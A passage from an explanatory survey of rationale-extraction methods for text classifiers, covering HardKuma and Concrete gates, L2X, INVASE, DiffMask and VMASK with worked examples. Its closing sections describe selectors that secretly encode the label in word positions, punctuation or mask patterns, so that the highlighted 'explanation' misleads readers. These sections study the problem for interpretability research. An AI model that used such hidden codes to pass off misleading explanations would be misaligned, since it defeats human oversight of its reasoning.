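With noise of 0.5, raising a from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the gate from 0.575 to about 0.583. This change affects the loss through the predictor, so the selector gets a gradient. With noise of 0.1, the same change moves t from −0.057 to −0.054, and clipping returns 0 both times. A clipped sample therefore passes no gradient from the prediction to the selector. In this example, 36% of the draws are clipped.

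The clipped gate also has flat stretches, but its gradient is exact when averaged over the noise. The gate moves continuously from 0 up the slope to 1, so when its parameters change, the whole change in its average comes from samples on the slope, where the derivative measures it correctly. The average of a 0-or-1 gate changes only because the gate jumps for some values of u, and the derivative misses those jumps.

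The gradient can still be noisy. With a = 0.2 and b = 3, the gate is 0 in 94% of draws, and in those draws the predictor's loss has no gradient for the gate's parameters. The penalty for selected words, which Bastings and colleagues compute from P(gate = 0) rather than from the sample, has a gradient on every draw and always pushes towards closing the gate. A selector that closes the gate of a useful word early in training may therefore take a long time to reopen it. Louizos and colleagues didn't expect the missing gradients to cause trouble, since the rectified linear units common in neural networks also output 0 with zero slope for negative inputs. They add that the noise helps because some samples still fall between 0 and 1, where the gradient isn't zero, even if the gate would be clipped without noise.

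### Rounding errors

Computers can evaluate the Kumaraswamy formulas inaccurately. Wasserman and Mateos traced the errors to subtractions from 1. Their inverse cdf, which uses u where Bastings and colleagues have 1 − u, includes the term 1 − u^(1/b). If b is very large, u^(1/b) is so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1, and the difference becomes 0.

They demonstrated this in the machine-learning library PyTorch with b set to 2²⁴. About 39.3% of the samples were exactly 0, a value that the Kumaraswamy distribution cannot produce. These samples had infinite gradients, which made the parameters infinite at the next update, after which the network produced only invalid numbers. Wasserman and Mateos fixed the problem by working with logarithms and switching between two ways of computing log(1 − eˣ), depending on which is accurate for the given x. In their experiments with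 networks that compress and reconstruct images, models trained reliably with the fix and failed with invalid numbers without it. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle for Accurate and Stable Score-Based Density Ratio* (2026), which deals with an unrelated statistical problem, cites their analysis and computes powers through a more accurate logarithm function to keep its gradients stable.

None of these experiments involved rationales. In a HardKuma gate, a false 0 would stretch to −0.1 and clip to 0, so the gate would look like any other closed gate even if the correct value were well above 0. But gates shouldn't need parameters extreme enough to cause this. Wasserman and Mateos criticise an older workaround, which limits a and b to between about 0.1 and 18, for ruling out many shapes. That range is wide enough for a gate, which is almost certain to be 0 at one extreme and is exactly 1 in about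 98% of draws at the other.

### Expected length and expected switches

Lei and colleagues counted the selected words in each sampled mask and the switches between selected and unselected words. With HardKuma gates, the program can compute the average of both counts over all masks without sampling any.

For a single word, the number of open gates is 1 if its gate isn't zero and 0 otherwise, and the average of such a quantity is just the probability of a 1. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected number of open gates in a text is

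E[open gates] = Σ (1 − P(zᵢ = 0))

where zᵢ is the gate of word i. This is the expected L0. It is a smooth function of every a and b, so ordinary backpropagation can reduce it.

A switch occurs between two neighbouring words if the first gate is zero and the second isn't, or the reverse. If the selector draws the gates independently once it has seen the text, the probability of each case is a product:

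E[switches] = Σ [P(zᵢ = 0) · (1 − P(zᵢ₊₁ = 0)) + (1 − P(zᵢ = 0)) · P(zᵢ₊₁ = 0)]

If the gates for the three words in "flat and stale" have probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 of being closed, the expected number of open gates is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 2.2. Each of the two neighbouring pairs has a 0.58 chance of a switch, so the expected number of switches is 1.16. Lowering the middle probability to 0.1 raises the expected length to 2.7 and cuts the expected number of switches to 0.36. If the penalty for a switch is twice the penalty for a word, as in Lei and colleagues' beer experiments, this change lowers the total penalty even if "and" contributes nothing to the prediction. Filler words can therefore end up in a HardKuma rationale for the same reason as in the earlier rationales.

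The formulas are exact only for independent gates. For the beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues let each gate depend on the gates drawn before it, as in Lei and colleagues' recurrent selector. The shape parameters of a word's gate then depend on the earlier samples. The program therefore computes the probabilities along one sampled sequence, so the result is again an estimate.

### Setting the selection rate in advance

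With Lei and colleagues' fixed penalties, getting rationales of a certain length takes trial and error. Bastings and colleagues instead fix the rate and let training find the penalty. They use Lagrangian relaxation, a standard way of turning a constraint into an adjustable penalty:

max over λ, min over the networks: prediction loss + λ · (expected selection rate − target rate)

Training adjusts the two networks to minimize this expression and λ to maximize it. The derivative with respect to λ is the gap between the expected rate and the target. If the target is 10% and the model selects 25%, the gap is 0.15, so λ rises, which increases the penalty for selecting words. If the rate drops to 6%, the gap is −0.04, and λ falls. It stops changing only when the rate matches the target. λ can also become negative, which rewards the selector for keeping more words, something a fixed positive penalty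 never does. This should help with selectors that close every gate.

Lagrangian relaxation can also control the number of switches, but for the beer reviews Bastings and colleagues used it only to set the selection rate and chose the switch penalty from four fixed values. They also tried it with 0-or-1 gates and REINFORCE, but it made training unstable and some models selected every word, so the 0-or-1 models in their comparisons have fixed penalties.

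Someone still has to choose the target, and a good value for one task may be wrong for another. In their experiments, selecting 7% of a beer review was enough to find the right sentences, but for sentences from film reviews, the classifier needed about 40% of the words to match its full-text accuracy on the validation data.

### Beer, films and pairs of sentences

On the annotated beer reviews, replacing 0-or-1 gates with HardKuma gates made a large difference to precision only for palate, where it rose from 80.5% to 89.8%. Bastings and colleagues also predicted all the ratings at once from varying amounts of text. HardKuma had the lower error when the models selected little text, but the gap narrowed as they selected more. Using the full text gave the lowest error.

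The second test used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, with five labels from very negative to very positive. HardKuma was more accurate than the 0-or-1 model at every selection rate on the validation data. At about 40% of the text, the test scores were:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0-or-1 gates | 42.22% |
| HardKuma gates | 45.84% |
| Full text | 47.4% ± 0.8 |

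The selected words gave a slightly lower score than the full text, even though two-fifths of a sentence is long for a rationale. Bastings and colleagues used the treebank's sentiment labels for single words to examine what each model removed when about a quarter of the words were selected. Most of the removed words were neutral, and HardKuma removed relatively more neutral words than the 0-or-1 model. This suggests that HardKuma is better at finding words that express an opinion, but the labels come from people and can't show which words the predictor used.

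These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the better gradient. The HardKuma models also had an adjustable penalty, and their gates could take values between 0 and 1, which give the predictor more information than a 0-or-1 gate can. Bastings and colleagues didn't test Hard Concrete gates on these tasks, so the choice of the Kumaraswamy distribution may not matter much. They report a margin of variation for the full-text model but not for the HardKuma score on SST. This omission matters because Jain and colleagues later found that the results of such models vary considerably with the random seed.

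In the third experiment, the gates applied to pairs of words. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Bastings and colleagues started with the decomposable attention model, which compares every word in one sentence with every word in the other and stores the attention weights in a grid, where softmax makes every cell positive. They replaced each cell with a HardKuma gate and set a target of 10% non-zero cells. In the trained model, 8.5% of the cells were non-zero, and test accuracy was 85.5%, against 86.5% with ordinary attention.

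So the model can drop more than 90% of the links between words and lose one percentage point of accuracy. The grid becomes much easier to read, but it isn't a rationale in the usual sense, because a zero cell removes only the link between two words. Either word may still affect the prediction through its links with other words.

### A gate of 0.3

Random gates are useful in training, but a user who submits the same review twice should get the same explanation. Bastings and colleagues therefore use a deterministic rule at test time. For each word, the program checks whether the gate is most likely to be 0, 1 or in between. It sets the gate to 0 or 1 if either is the most likely, and otherwise to the mean of the underlying Kumaraswamy distribution. The table shows the results of the rule for four pairs of shape parameters.

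| a, b | P(gate = 0) | P(in between) | P(gate = 1) | Gate at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 3 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 3, 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The rule guarantees the same mask only for an identical text, and a slightly edited one may get a different selection.

The second and third rows are a problem for the explanation because a reader sees each word as either highlighted or not, while a gate of 0.3 neither keeps the word nor removes it. The predictor receives the word's vector at 30% of its length, which is still enough to identify the word. If the gate for a certain type of word were always 0.3, the predictor could learn weights about three times as large and undo the reduction. A gate's size is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the word matters.

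Bastings and colleagues count every word with a non-zero gate as selected, including in their precision figures. This is cautious, because words outside the highlight then have no direct effect on the predictor, but the highlight may include words that the predictor hardly uses. Their expected L0 penalty follows the same definition and treats a gate of 0.3 the same as a gate of 1. The selector therefore can't lower the penalty by keeping many gates only slightly open, as it could if the penalty were on the sum of the gate values.

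Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, made the opposite choice, counting a word as part of the rationale only if its gate is exactly 1. Their system uses HardKuma gates to select words, looks up background knowledge about them, and writes an explanation in ordinary language before predicting the answer. In a model that multiplies word vectors by their gates, this rule would leave out a word with a gate of 0.9, although the predictor received it almost unchanged. In their system, leaving a word out does little to guarantee that the prediction doesn't depend on it, because the final predictor also receives a representation of the whole input. They also went back to fixed penalty weights, which they chose by task accuracy.

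Rounding every gate to 0 or 1 after training would give a clear highlight, but the predictor would then receive inputs unlike those it was trained on, and its predictions could change. Bastings and colleagues report how many gates were not zero, but not how many of these were exactly 1, so their results don't show how often rounding would change a gate.

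## 2018–2020: gates that explain a classifier already trained

Lei et al. and Bastings et al. built new classifiers that predict from a few selected words. Their rationales explain those new classifiers, so they are of little use to someone who wants to know why an existing classifier labelled a review negative. From 2018, researchers adapted the gates to existing classifiers. The main change can be as small as training the predictor to output different numbers, but it determines what the selected words explain.

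### Three things to explain

Selected words can explain the prediction of a model trained jointly with the selector, the prediction of an existing classifier, or the relation between texts and labels in the data. The earlier beer review reads, "A lovely amber colour, but the taste is flat and stale. I poured half of it away." Suppose its true label is negative, but an existing classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.8.

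For a jointly trained model, the target is the true label. The prediction loss is −log g(negative), where g is the predictor's output, so training rewards the selector for keeping words like "flat and stale". To explain the existing classifier, the target becomes the classifier's own output, and the loss is

−0.8 · log g(positive) − 0.2 · log g(negative)

The loss is lowest when the predictor also outputs 0.8 and 0.2. The selector now achieves a lower loss by keeping "lovely amber colour", which may have caused the classifier's error. The formula doesn't include the true label, so this training works on unlabelled texts.

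When the aim is to explain the data, the target is again the true label, but the selection has to meet a higher standard. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, describe the goal as the smallest selection that gives the label the same probabilities as the full input. Those probabilities can come from a trained model or from the population that produced the data. A selection based on a poor model may still explain that model's predictions, but it is evidence about the data only if the model's probabilities are close to the true ones. Even then, the selection can be incomplete. "I poured half of it away" probably goes with low ratings too, but a selector penalized for every word will drop it if "flat and stale" is enough.

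Sun and colleagues separate joint from post-hoc methods by when the training happens. This leaves out the predictor that evaluates the selections, which may be the existing classifier or a new network. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, distinguish four cases by predictor and target:

| Predictor | Trained on true labels | Trained on the existing classifier's outputs |
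|---|---|---|
| New network | Explains the new model | Explains the existing classifier through an imitation |
| Existing classifier, unchanged | Explains the selector and classifier as a combined model | Explains the existing classifier directly |

The combined model in the bottom left can be misleading. A selector trained on true labels could hide "lovely amber colour" so that the classifier labels the review correctly. The selected words would then explain a correct prediction that the classifier didn't make from the full review.

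### L2X: selecting a fixed number of words

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, train a selector and a new predictor on the outputs of an existing classifier. Their method, L2X, looks for the k words with the highest mutual information with the classifier's output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the selected words X_S and the classifier's label Y, it is

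I(X_S; Y) = E[log P(Y | X_S)] − E[log P(Y)]

The second term doesn't depend on the selection, so L2X only has to maximise the first. For "flat and stale", P(negative | X_S) is the average probability that the classifier gives "negative" across all reviews with those words in those positions. Nobody can compute this average for every possible selection, so the new predictor g estimates it. By Jensen's inequality, the estimate can't make the selection look better than it is on average:

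E[log P(Y | X_S)] ≥ E[log g(Y | X_S)]

If the correct probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the left side is −0.325. A predictor that outputs 0.7 and 0.3 gives −0.441 on the right, and the two sides are equal only if the predictor outputs 0.9 and 0.1. L2X trains both networks to raise the right side, which is called a variational lower bound. In practice, this means maximising

E[Σ P(y | full text) · log g(y | selected words)]

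where the sum covers the labels and P is the existing classifier's output. Apart from the target, this is the usual prediction loss of a select-then-predict model. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes g as a surrogate for the classifier and notes that the link to mutual information is exact only if g gives the correct probabilities for the selected words.

L2X sets the number of words through its sampling method. The selector gives every word in the text a weight. The program adds random noise to the logarithms of the weights, divides by a temperature of 0.1 and applies a softmax. The result is a Concrete sample, a list of positive numbers that sum to 1, usually with one number close to 1. Each sample therefore comes close to choosing a single word. The program draws k samples and uses the largest of a word's k values as its gate. With k = 2, it might draw:

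| | taste | flat | and | stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Second sample | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Gate | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

Both samples can choose the same word, in which case only one gate comes close to 1. This happens about half the time if "flat" and "stale" have equal weights and the other weights are negligible. Like other plain Concrete gates, these never reach exactly 0. To explain a text, the program leaves out the noise and picks the k words with the largest weights. This requires one pass through the selector, whereas LIME needs thousands of runs of the classifier for each text.

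Chen and colleagues tested L2X on film reviews averaging 231 words, with a classifier that was about 90% accurate. They used L2X to select ten words per review, replaced the rest with zeros and gave the result to the original classifier. In over 90% of cases, the classifier gave the same label as it had for the full review. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier's label 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% in an earlier study that showed people the full reviews.

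The first result is more relevant to faithfulness because it comes from the classifier that L2X is supposed to explain. The second depends on human judgement, so it doesn't test faithfulness. The published results for these reviews cover only L2X, so we can't compare its choices with ten words chosen by LIME.

### INVASE: selecting as many words as needed

In L2X, the user chooses k, the number of words selected from every text. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets that number vary. Its selector draws a Bernoulli gate for each input feature, here a word, as Lei and colleagues' independent selector does. An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for each selected word, so a review with one decisive phrase can get a shorter selection than one with mixed evidence.

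INVASE trains the selector with REINFORCE and adds a third network, h, to reduce the noise. This network predicts the label from the full input. Jethani and colleagues write the objective as

maximise E[log g(y | selected words) − log h(y | full text) − λ · (words selected)]

The middle term is a baseline, also called a control variate. It reflects how difficult each text is, unlike a running average of past losses.

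Suppose the full-text network gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on an easy review and 0.60 on a hard one, and sampled masks lower these to 0.90 and 0.55. The prediction losses for the masks are 0.11 and 0.60, so compared with a running average of 0.35, the first mask would look good and the second bad. Subtracting each review's full-text loss instead leaves 0.05 and 0.09, which shows that both masks lost little information. Sampling noise remains, and *Hide&Seek*, a later method with fully differentiable training, lists the lack of differentiability in earlier methods among the problems that can slow training.

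INVASE can explain different things depending on where the labels y come from. If they come from the data, it explains the new predictor and, if that predictor is good enough, the data. It can also explain an existing classifier by training the new predictor on that classifier's labels, so that the predictor imitates it. Senetaire and colleagues put INVASE in the second group, while Jethani and colleagues' definition covers both uses.

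A new predictor trained to imitate a classifier can match its outputs by using different words. If most reviews with "but" also contain a complaint, for example, the new predictor can reproduce most outputs of the earlier classifier that relied on "but" from phrases like "flat and stale". The selector may then highlight words that the classifier never used. Giving the selected words to the original classifier would reveal this, because without "but" it would no longer predict "negative". The new predictor can also learn to use the pattern of selected features as a signal. Jethani and colleagues, for example, got 96% accuracy on handwritten digits from an L2X model that selected one pixel.

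### DiffMask: leaving the classifier unchanged

The alternative is to give the masked text to the existing classifier, which removes the risk of explaining an imitation of it. The classifier's output may still be hard to interpret, because it learned from complete texts. Jethani and colleagues object that masked inputs come from a different distribution, so nobody knows what to expect. If the classifier receives "flat and stale" and seventeen vectors of zeros, the zeros may partly determine its output.

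De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, try to reduce this problem by learning what to put in place of a removed word. Their method, DiffMask, works as follows:

1. The classifier processes the full text, and the program records its output and its hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token at every layer.
2. A small network for each layer uses a token's word vector and hidden state to compute a gate. The program multiplies the gates up to a chosen layer, so a single 0 removes the token.
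3. The program mixes each word vector x with a replacement vector b, using the combined gate z: z · x + (1 − z) · b. DiffMask learns one b for all texts.
4. The classifier processes the altered text, and the program compares the two outputs.

The gates follow a version of the Hard Concrete distribution that can be exactly 0 but not exactly 1. Like Bastings and colleagues, De Cao and colleagues count a token as kept if its gate is non-zero.

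Bastings and colleagues limited the selection rate and minimised the prediction loss. DiffMask does the reverse, minimising the number of open gates while limiting the change in the classifier's output:

max over λ ≥ 0, min over the gate networks and b: Σ [open gates + λ · (D − m)]

The sum covers all the texts, D is the divergence between the output for the full text and the output for the altered text, and m is the limit. For sentiment classification, De Cao and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a limit of 0.5, which allows fairly large changes. With two labels, if the probability of "negative" falls from 0.93 to 0.50, the divergence is only 0.44. Because all texts share the same λ, training in effect limits the average divergence, so the divergence for a single text can exceed m.

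### Counting eights and ones

De Cao and colleagues built a toy task to check DiffMask against a known answer. The model receives a sequence of up to ten digits and a query of two digits. If the query is 8 and 1, the model has to decide whether the sequence contains more 8s than 1s. Its first layer combines the query with one digit at a time, and a recurrent layer then processes the results in order. The model is over 99% accurate.

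The first layer's outputs for 8s and 1s are clearly separate from those for the other digits. De Cao and colleagues conclude that this layer picks out the relevant digits and the recurrent layer counts them. A correct explanation at this layer should therefore give equal importance to every 8 and every 1, and none to the rest. They measured how far several methods were from this answer with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match:

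| Method | Divergence from the known answer |
|---|---|
| Exact search for the smallest sufficient selection | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Guan and colleagues (2019) | 0.24 |
| Schulz and colleagues (2020) | 0.18 |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |

For a sequence like 8 3 1 8 5, exact search keeps a single 8, which is sufficient because a lone 8 still gives more 8s than 1s. But the model must have counted both the 8s and the 1s in the full sequence, or it couldn't be so accurate. De Cao and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias, because once the answer is known, the search can remove inputs that the model needed to reach it.

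They argue that fitting a separate mask to each example causes this bias, and that sharing the gate networks across all examples helps avoid it. At the input layer, a DiffMask gate network has only the vector for one digit, which contains no information about the query. It can't determine whether a 3 is relevant, so it keeps every digit. After the first layer, the hidden states include the query, and the gate network can remove everything except the 8s and 1s.

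De Cao and colleagues also tested DiffMask on a sentiment classifier, fitting the gates and the replacement vector to one sentence at a time. When they masked hidden states this way, DiffMask closed every gate at every layer. The replacement vector had adapted to that one sentence, so the classifier could give almost the same output without any of the original states. The mask therefore met the limit on divergence without explaining the classifier's output.

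The toy task favours DiffMask because its gates use hidden states in which the relevant digits are already separate. In a large classifier, this separation may be less clear. An open gate is weaker evidence than a closed one, since the small gate network may have failed to close it for an unnecessary token.

### Sentiment and question answering

De Cao and colleagues also compared differentiable gates with REINFORCE on a small sentiment classifier. This time they fitted a mask to each sentence. For sentences of up to 25 words, they could find the smallest sufficient selection by exact search and check how close each method came to it. The differentiable gates found an optimal mask for 33% of the sentences and REINFORCE for 9%, though both kept about a third of the words. This is better evidence for the differentiable gates than Bastings and colleagues' comparison, because neither method had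 to train a predictor at the same time.

With the shared gate networks restored, DiffMask removed 46.3% of the input tokens for a BERT classifier with five sentiment labels. The classifier's F1 score went from 37.9% to 38.3%, though the score could stay level even if some individual predictions changed. Adjectives and nouns mostly stayed, while determiners, pronouns and punctuation could be removed. Across five random seeds, the importance scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

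The question-answering experiment used a larger BERT model that finds the answer to a question in a passage. One question was where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised for the Super Bowl. The passage said they practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott, and gave similar details for the Panthers. Exact search kept little besides the answer and dropped the question, because the model returns "Stanford University" if it receives only those words. Besides the answer, DiffMask kept the question, both mentions of practising and the other place names. It could drop "Santa Clara Marriott" only with the hidden states from 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers.

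With gates based on the higher layers, DiffMask could remove more than 95% of the tokens while the model kept its original answer over 90% of the time. The smallest sets of remaining tokens show what is enough for the answer once most of the processing is done. The earlier layers are more informative about which tokens the model used along the way.

### VMASK: training the classifier with its gates

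A classifier trained on masked texts should be less sensitive to missing words. In *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Chen and Ji (2020) put a layer of random gates after the word vectors and train it together with the classifier on the true labels. In this method, VMASK, the probability that a gate is open depends only on the word. The gate for "flat" is therefore equally likely to be open in every review, and the gates are a global explanation of which words matter for the task.

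Chen and Ji derive the objective from the information bottleneck, the idea of keeping information about the label while discarding other information about the text. They compare the gates with a prior under which every gate is open half the time. The objective then simplifies to

maximise E[log p(true label)] + β · H(gates)

Here β is a fixed weight and H is the entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest when every gate has a probability of 0.5. An irrelevant word's gate tends to stay near 0.5 because moving it away doesn't improve the objective, whereas a length penalty would push it towards 0. In a model trained on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the ten most frequent words had probabilities around 0.5, while important sentiment words, including rare ones like "craveable", had probabilities above 0.8.

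After training, VMASK multiplies each word vector by its gate's probability, so the vector of a word with a probability of 0.5 still reaches the classifier, at half its original length. VMASK therefore doesn't produce a rationale for a single prediction. Chen and Ji use LIME and a similar method for that.

They tested VMASK with three types of network on seven datasets, and it was more accurate than the ordinary classifier in all 21 comparisons, by between 0.01 and 2.6 percentage points. They also deleted the five words that LIME ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the predicted label fell. The results for BERT on four of the datasets were:

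| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, VMASK | Fall in probability, ordinary | Fall in probability, VMASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 91.80% | 93.04% | 10.63 | 12.64 |
| Film sentences, five labels | 53.43% | 54.53% | 36.00 | 36.16 |
| Film sentences, two labels | 92.25% | 92.26% | 35.89 | 46.87 |
| News topics | 93.59% | 94.24% | 7.00 | 8.47 |

A larger fall suggests that the prediction depends more on the five words. But the comparison involves two different classifiers, so it doesn't show that LIME explains either one more accurately. VMASK may have produced a classifier that relies on fewer words, which would fit Chen and Ji's aim of making the classifier itself easier to explain.

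The drawback is that users have to replace the classifier they wanted to understand. In Chen and Ji's examples, the ordinary and VMASK models make the same correct predictions, but LIME highlights sentiment words for VMASK and words such as "plot", "of" and "to" for the ordinary model. If the ordinary model relied on "plot", its users would need to know that, and they couldn't learn it from an explanation of the VMASK model.

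## 2019–2024: how a selector can pass the answer to the predictor

Joint training rewards any selection from which the predictor can recover the label, even if the selected words are unrelated to it. For example, the selector could keep a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. The predictor could then reach a low loss by learning which mark goes with which label, even though the explanation for each review would be only a punctuation mark.

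A selector can pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of words, a failure that *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls degeneration. In the paper's simplest case, the selector keeps only the first word if the text belongs to one class and only the last word if it belongs to the other. That single word is sufficient because the predictor can tell which end of the text it came from. Neither the prediction loss nor the penalties for length and switches discourage this.

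Yu and colleagues argue that the selector can pass the label to the predictor in any method that trains the two networks only to cooperate, if the selector is powerful enough to work out the label itself. They also point out that the unselected words can reveal the problem. If the selector keeps only a comma, words like "flat and stale" remain unselected, so another network could predict the label from them.

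### An adversary that receives the unselected words

Yu and colleagues therefore add a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the unselected words alone. The selector's loss gets an extra term:

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

L_p is the prediction loss with the selected words, L_c is the loss with the unselected words, and h is a fixed margin. Suppose h is 0.4 and L_p is 0.2. If the selector keeps only a comma, the complement predictor may also reach a loss of 0.2, and the penalty is 0.4. If the selector keeps every complaint in the review, L_c rises to about 0.69, the loss from guessing between two labels, and the penalty is 0. Carton, Mei and Resnick had used a similar adversary in 2018 to find personal attacks in social media posts.

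The second change concerns the selector, which normally receives only the text. Yu and colleagues suspected that it often fails to identify the label and then picks misleading words. Their "introspective" selector also receives a label predicted by a classifier trained beforehand on full texts. They acknowledge that this makes degeneration easier, because the selector only has to encode the label rather than infer it, so they recommend using it together with the adversary.

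One test used only the passages about appearance in beer reviews, so finding the right passage was not enough. Each model kept about eight words. A classifier was 87.1% accurate with the full text and 51.3% accurate with no words.

| Selector | Accuracy with selected words | Accuracy with unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Lei and colleagues, with adversary | 82.9% | 73.2% |
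| Introspective | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Introspective, with adversary | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The introspective selector without an adversary shows degeneration most clearly. Its predictor is almost as accurate as the full-text classifier, yet the unselected words are more useful for prediction than those left by a random selection. The selector evidently removed less evidence from the text than a random selection would have, so much of the predictor's accuracy must come from a code. On full reviews, with a tenth of the words selected, this selector's precision against human annotations was 68.4%, compared with 86.1% for Lei and colleagues' selector. Adding the adversary raised the introspective selector's precision to 85.7%.

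Even with the adversary, some evidence remains outside the rationale. The unselected words give an accuracy of 73.6%, far above 51.3%. Two human evaluators who saw only the unselected words guessed the label correctly 58.0% of the time for the full method and 63.5% for Lei and colleagues' method.

### "A lovely" as the reason for a negative label

Even a perfect adversary only ensures that the unselected words don't reveal the label. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues construct a model that shows why this isn't enough:

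1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Let the selector run this classifier and keep the first word of the text if the output is positive, or the first two words if it is negative.
3. Train the predictor to reproduce the classifier's output from the kept words.

The earlier beer review begins "A lovely amber colour". The classifier labels it negative, so the selector keeps "A lovely". The predictor receives two words and outputs "negative". The predictor can copy every output of the classifier this way, so if the classifier is 93% accurate, the whole model is too. The rationale is short, unbroken and sufficient, but it does not explain the label. The reason for the label lies in the classifier's processing of the full text, which is as hard to understand as before.

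The adversary would penalize this version because "flat and stale" is among the unselected words. But Zheng and colleagues point out that the selector can keep the informative words as well as the signal. For the beer review, it could keep "A lovely", "flat and stale" and "poured half of it away". The complement predictor then has little evidence of the label, and the predictor still only checks whether the second word is present. Yu and colleagues prove that a selection minimises their loss if it is sufficient, comprehensive and compact, and this one can be all three. Their loss measures how much the selected and unselected words reveal about the label, but not which selected words the predictor uses. The extra words also make the rationale look far more reasonable to a reader.

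In a version that is even harder to spot, the selector scores words by their similarity to a list of sentiment words. It keeps the three most negative words if the classifier's output is negative and the three most positive otherwise. For the beer review, these would probably include "flat" and "stale", even if the classifier relied on "but". A single network could then learn to imitate both the classifier and the selection rule, so the selector and predictor would look ordinary.

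Zheng and colleagues therefore want the selector itself explained. They compare a rationale to the vector that an image classifier computes just before its last layer. That vector also condenses the input, and similar images have similar vectors, but because a black-box network produces it, researchers rarely treat it as an explanation.

### What carries the message

In the two-word example, the number of kept words encodes the label. In Yu and colleagues' examples, the position of a word or the choice between a comma and a full stop encodes it. Two distinguishable selections are enough to encode the label in a two-class problem, and a selector has far more available. There are 15,504 ways to keep five of the twenty tokens in the beer review, and about 8 × 10¹⁴ ways to keep ten words of a 145-word review.

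Restricting the form of the rationale removes some of these possibilities. If the selector always keeps the same number of words, it can't encode the answer in that number, but it can still encode it in the words' positions. If the program deletes unselected words instead of replacing them with zeros, the predictor doesn't receive the positions directly, but the selector can still signal the answer by keeping a comma or a full stop. Even if the selector must keep exactly five consecutive tokens, it can choose among sixteen starting points in a twenty-token review.

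Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, use the term "Trojan explanation" for a rationale that carries information in a way its readers wouldn't expect. Their examples include codes based on the mask, punctuation and the number of capital letters. They also describe a default class. If a classifier sorts news into four topics, for instance, the selector could keep clear evidence for three and irrelevant words for the fourth. The predictor would then learn to choose the fourth topic when it finds no evidence for the others.

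They use the term "dominant selector" for the failure described earlier, in which the selector makes the decision itself and then keeps words that support it. Their invented film review reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." If "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, and the selector has learned to imitate human highlights, it classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but keeps "disappointed", since people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason.

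On its own, "disappointed" is weaker evidence of a negative label, since reviewers also write "not disappointed". But if the selector keeps the word only in reviews it has already classified as negative, the word becomes a reliable sign of that label. A reader would think the wrong prediction came from simply giving "disappointed" too much weight. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive, but the rationale doesn't show this.

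### One pixel out of 784

Jethani and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, codes of this kind are the best possible solution to the training problem. Their first lemma covers methods that train the selector and predictor jointly and penalize each additional feature selected, such as a word or pixel. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the optimal selector keeps at most one feature.

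The proof uses a simple code that assigns a different feature to each class. The selector determines the class and opens only the gate of the assigned feature. The predictor then identifies the class from which gate is open, without using the feature's value. Because the predictor never makes a mistake, no selection can have a lower prediction loss, and any selection with more features has a higher penalty.

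If the input doesn't fully determine the label, the selector can encode a probability instead. A text of twenty tokens has 21 possible masks, including the empty one, if the selector keeps at most one word, and 211 if it keeps at most two. With a two-word limit, there are more than enough masks to represent every whole percentage from 0 to 100, so the selector can pass the predictor the probability of a negative label to the nearest percentage point.

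The one-pixel L2X model mentioned earlier is an example. On MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, it identified the digit in 96.0% of test images, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image. The chosen pixel is often black background, and its value can't distinguish ten digits, but the selector can indicate the digit through the position it chooses.

### Features that decide which other features matter

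Jethani and colleagues' second lemma concerns control flow features, their term for features that only determine which other features are relevant. Their example is predicting death in patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, makes heart imaging the relevant evidence, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more relevant.

A selector could keep the troponin level and the relevant image. It could also keep only the image, because the predictor can infer which case applies from which image was selected. Both selections allow equally good predictions, but the second has a lower penalty because it keeps one feature fewer. By the lemma, the optimal selector leaves out the control flow feature whenever each case uses a different set of features. Here that feature is the troponin level, so the explanation omits a measurement that mattered for every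 patient.

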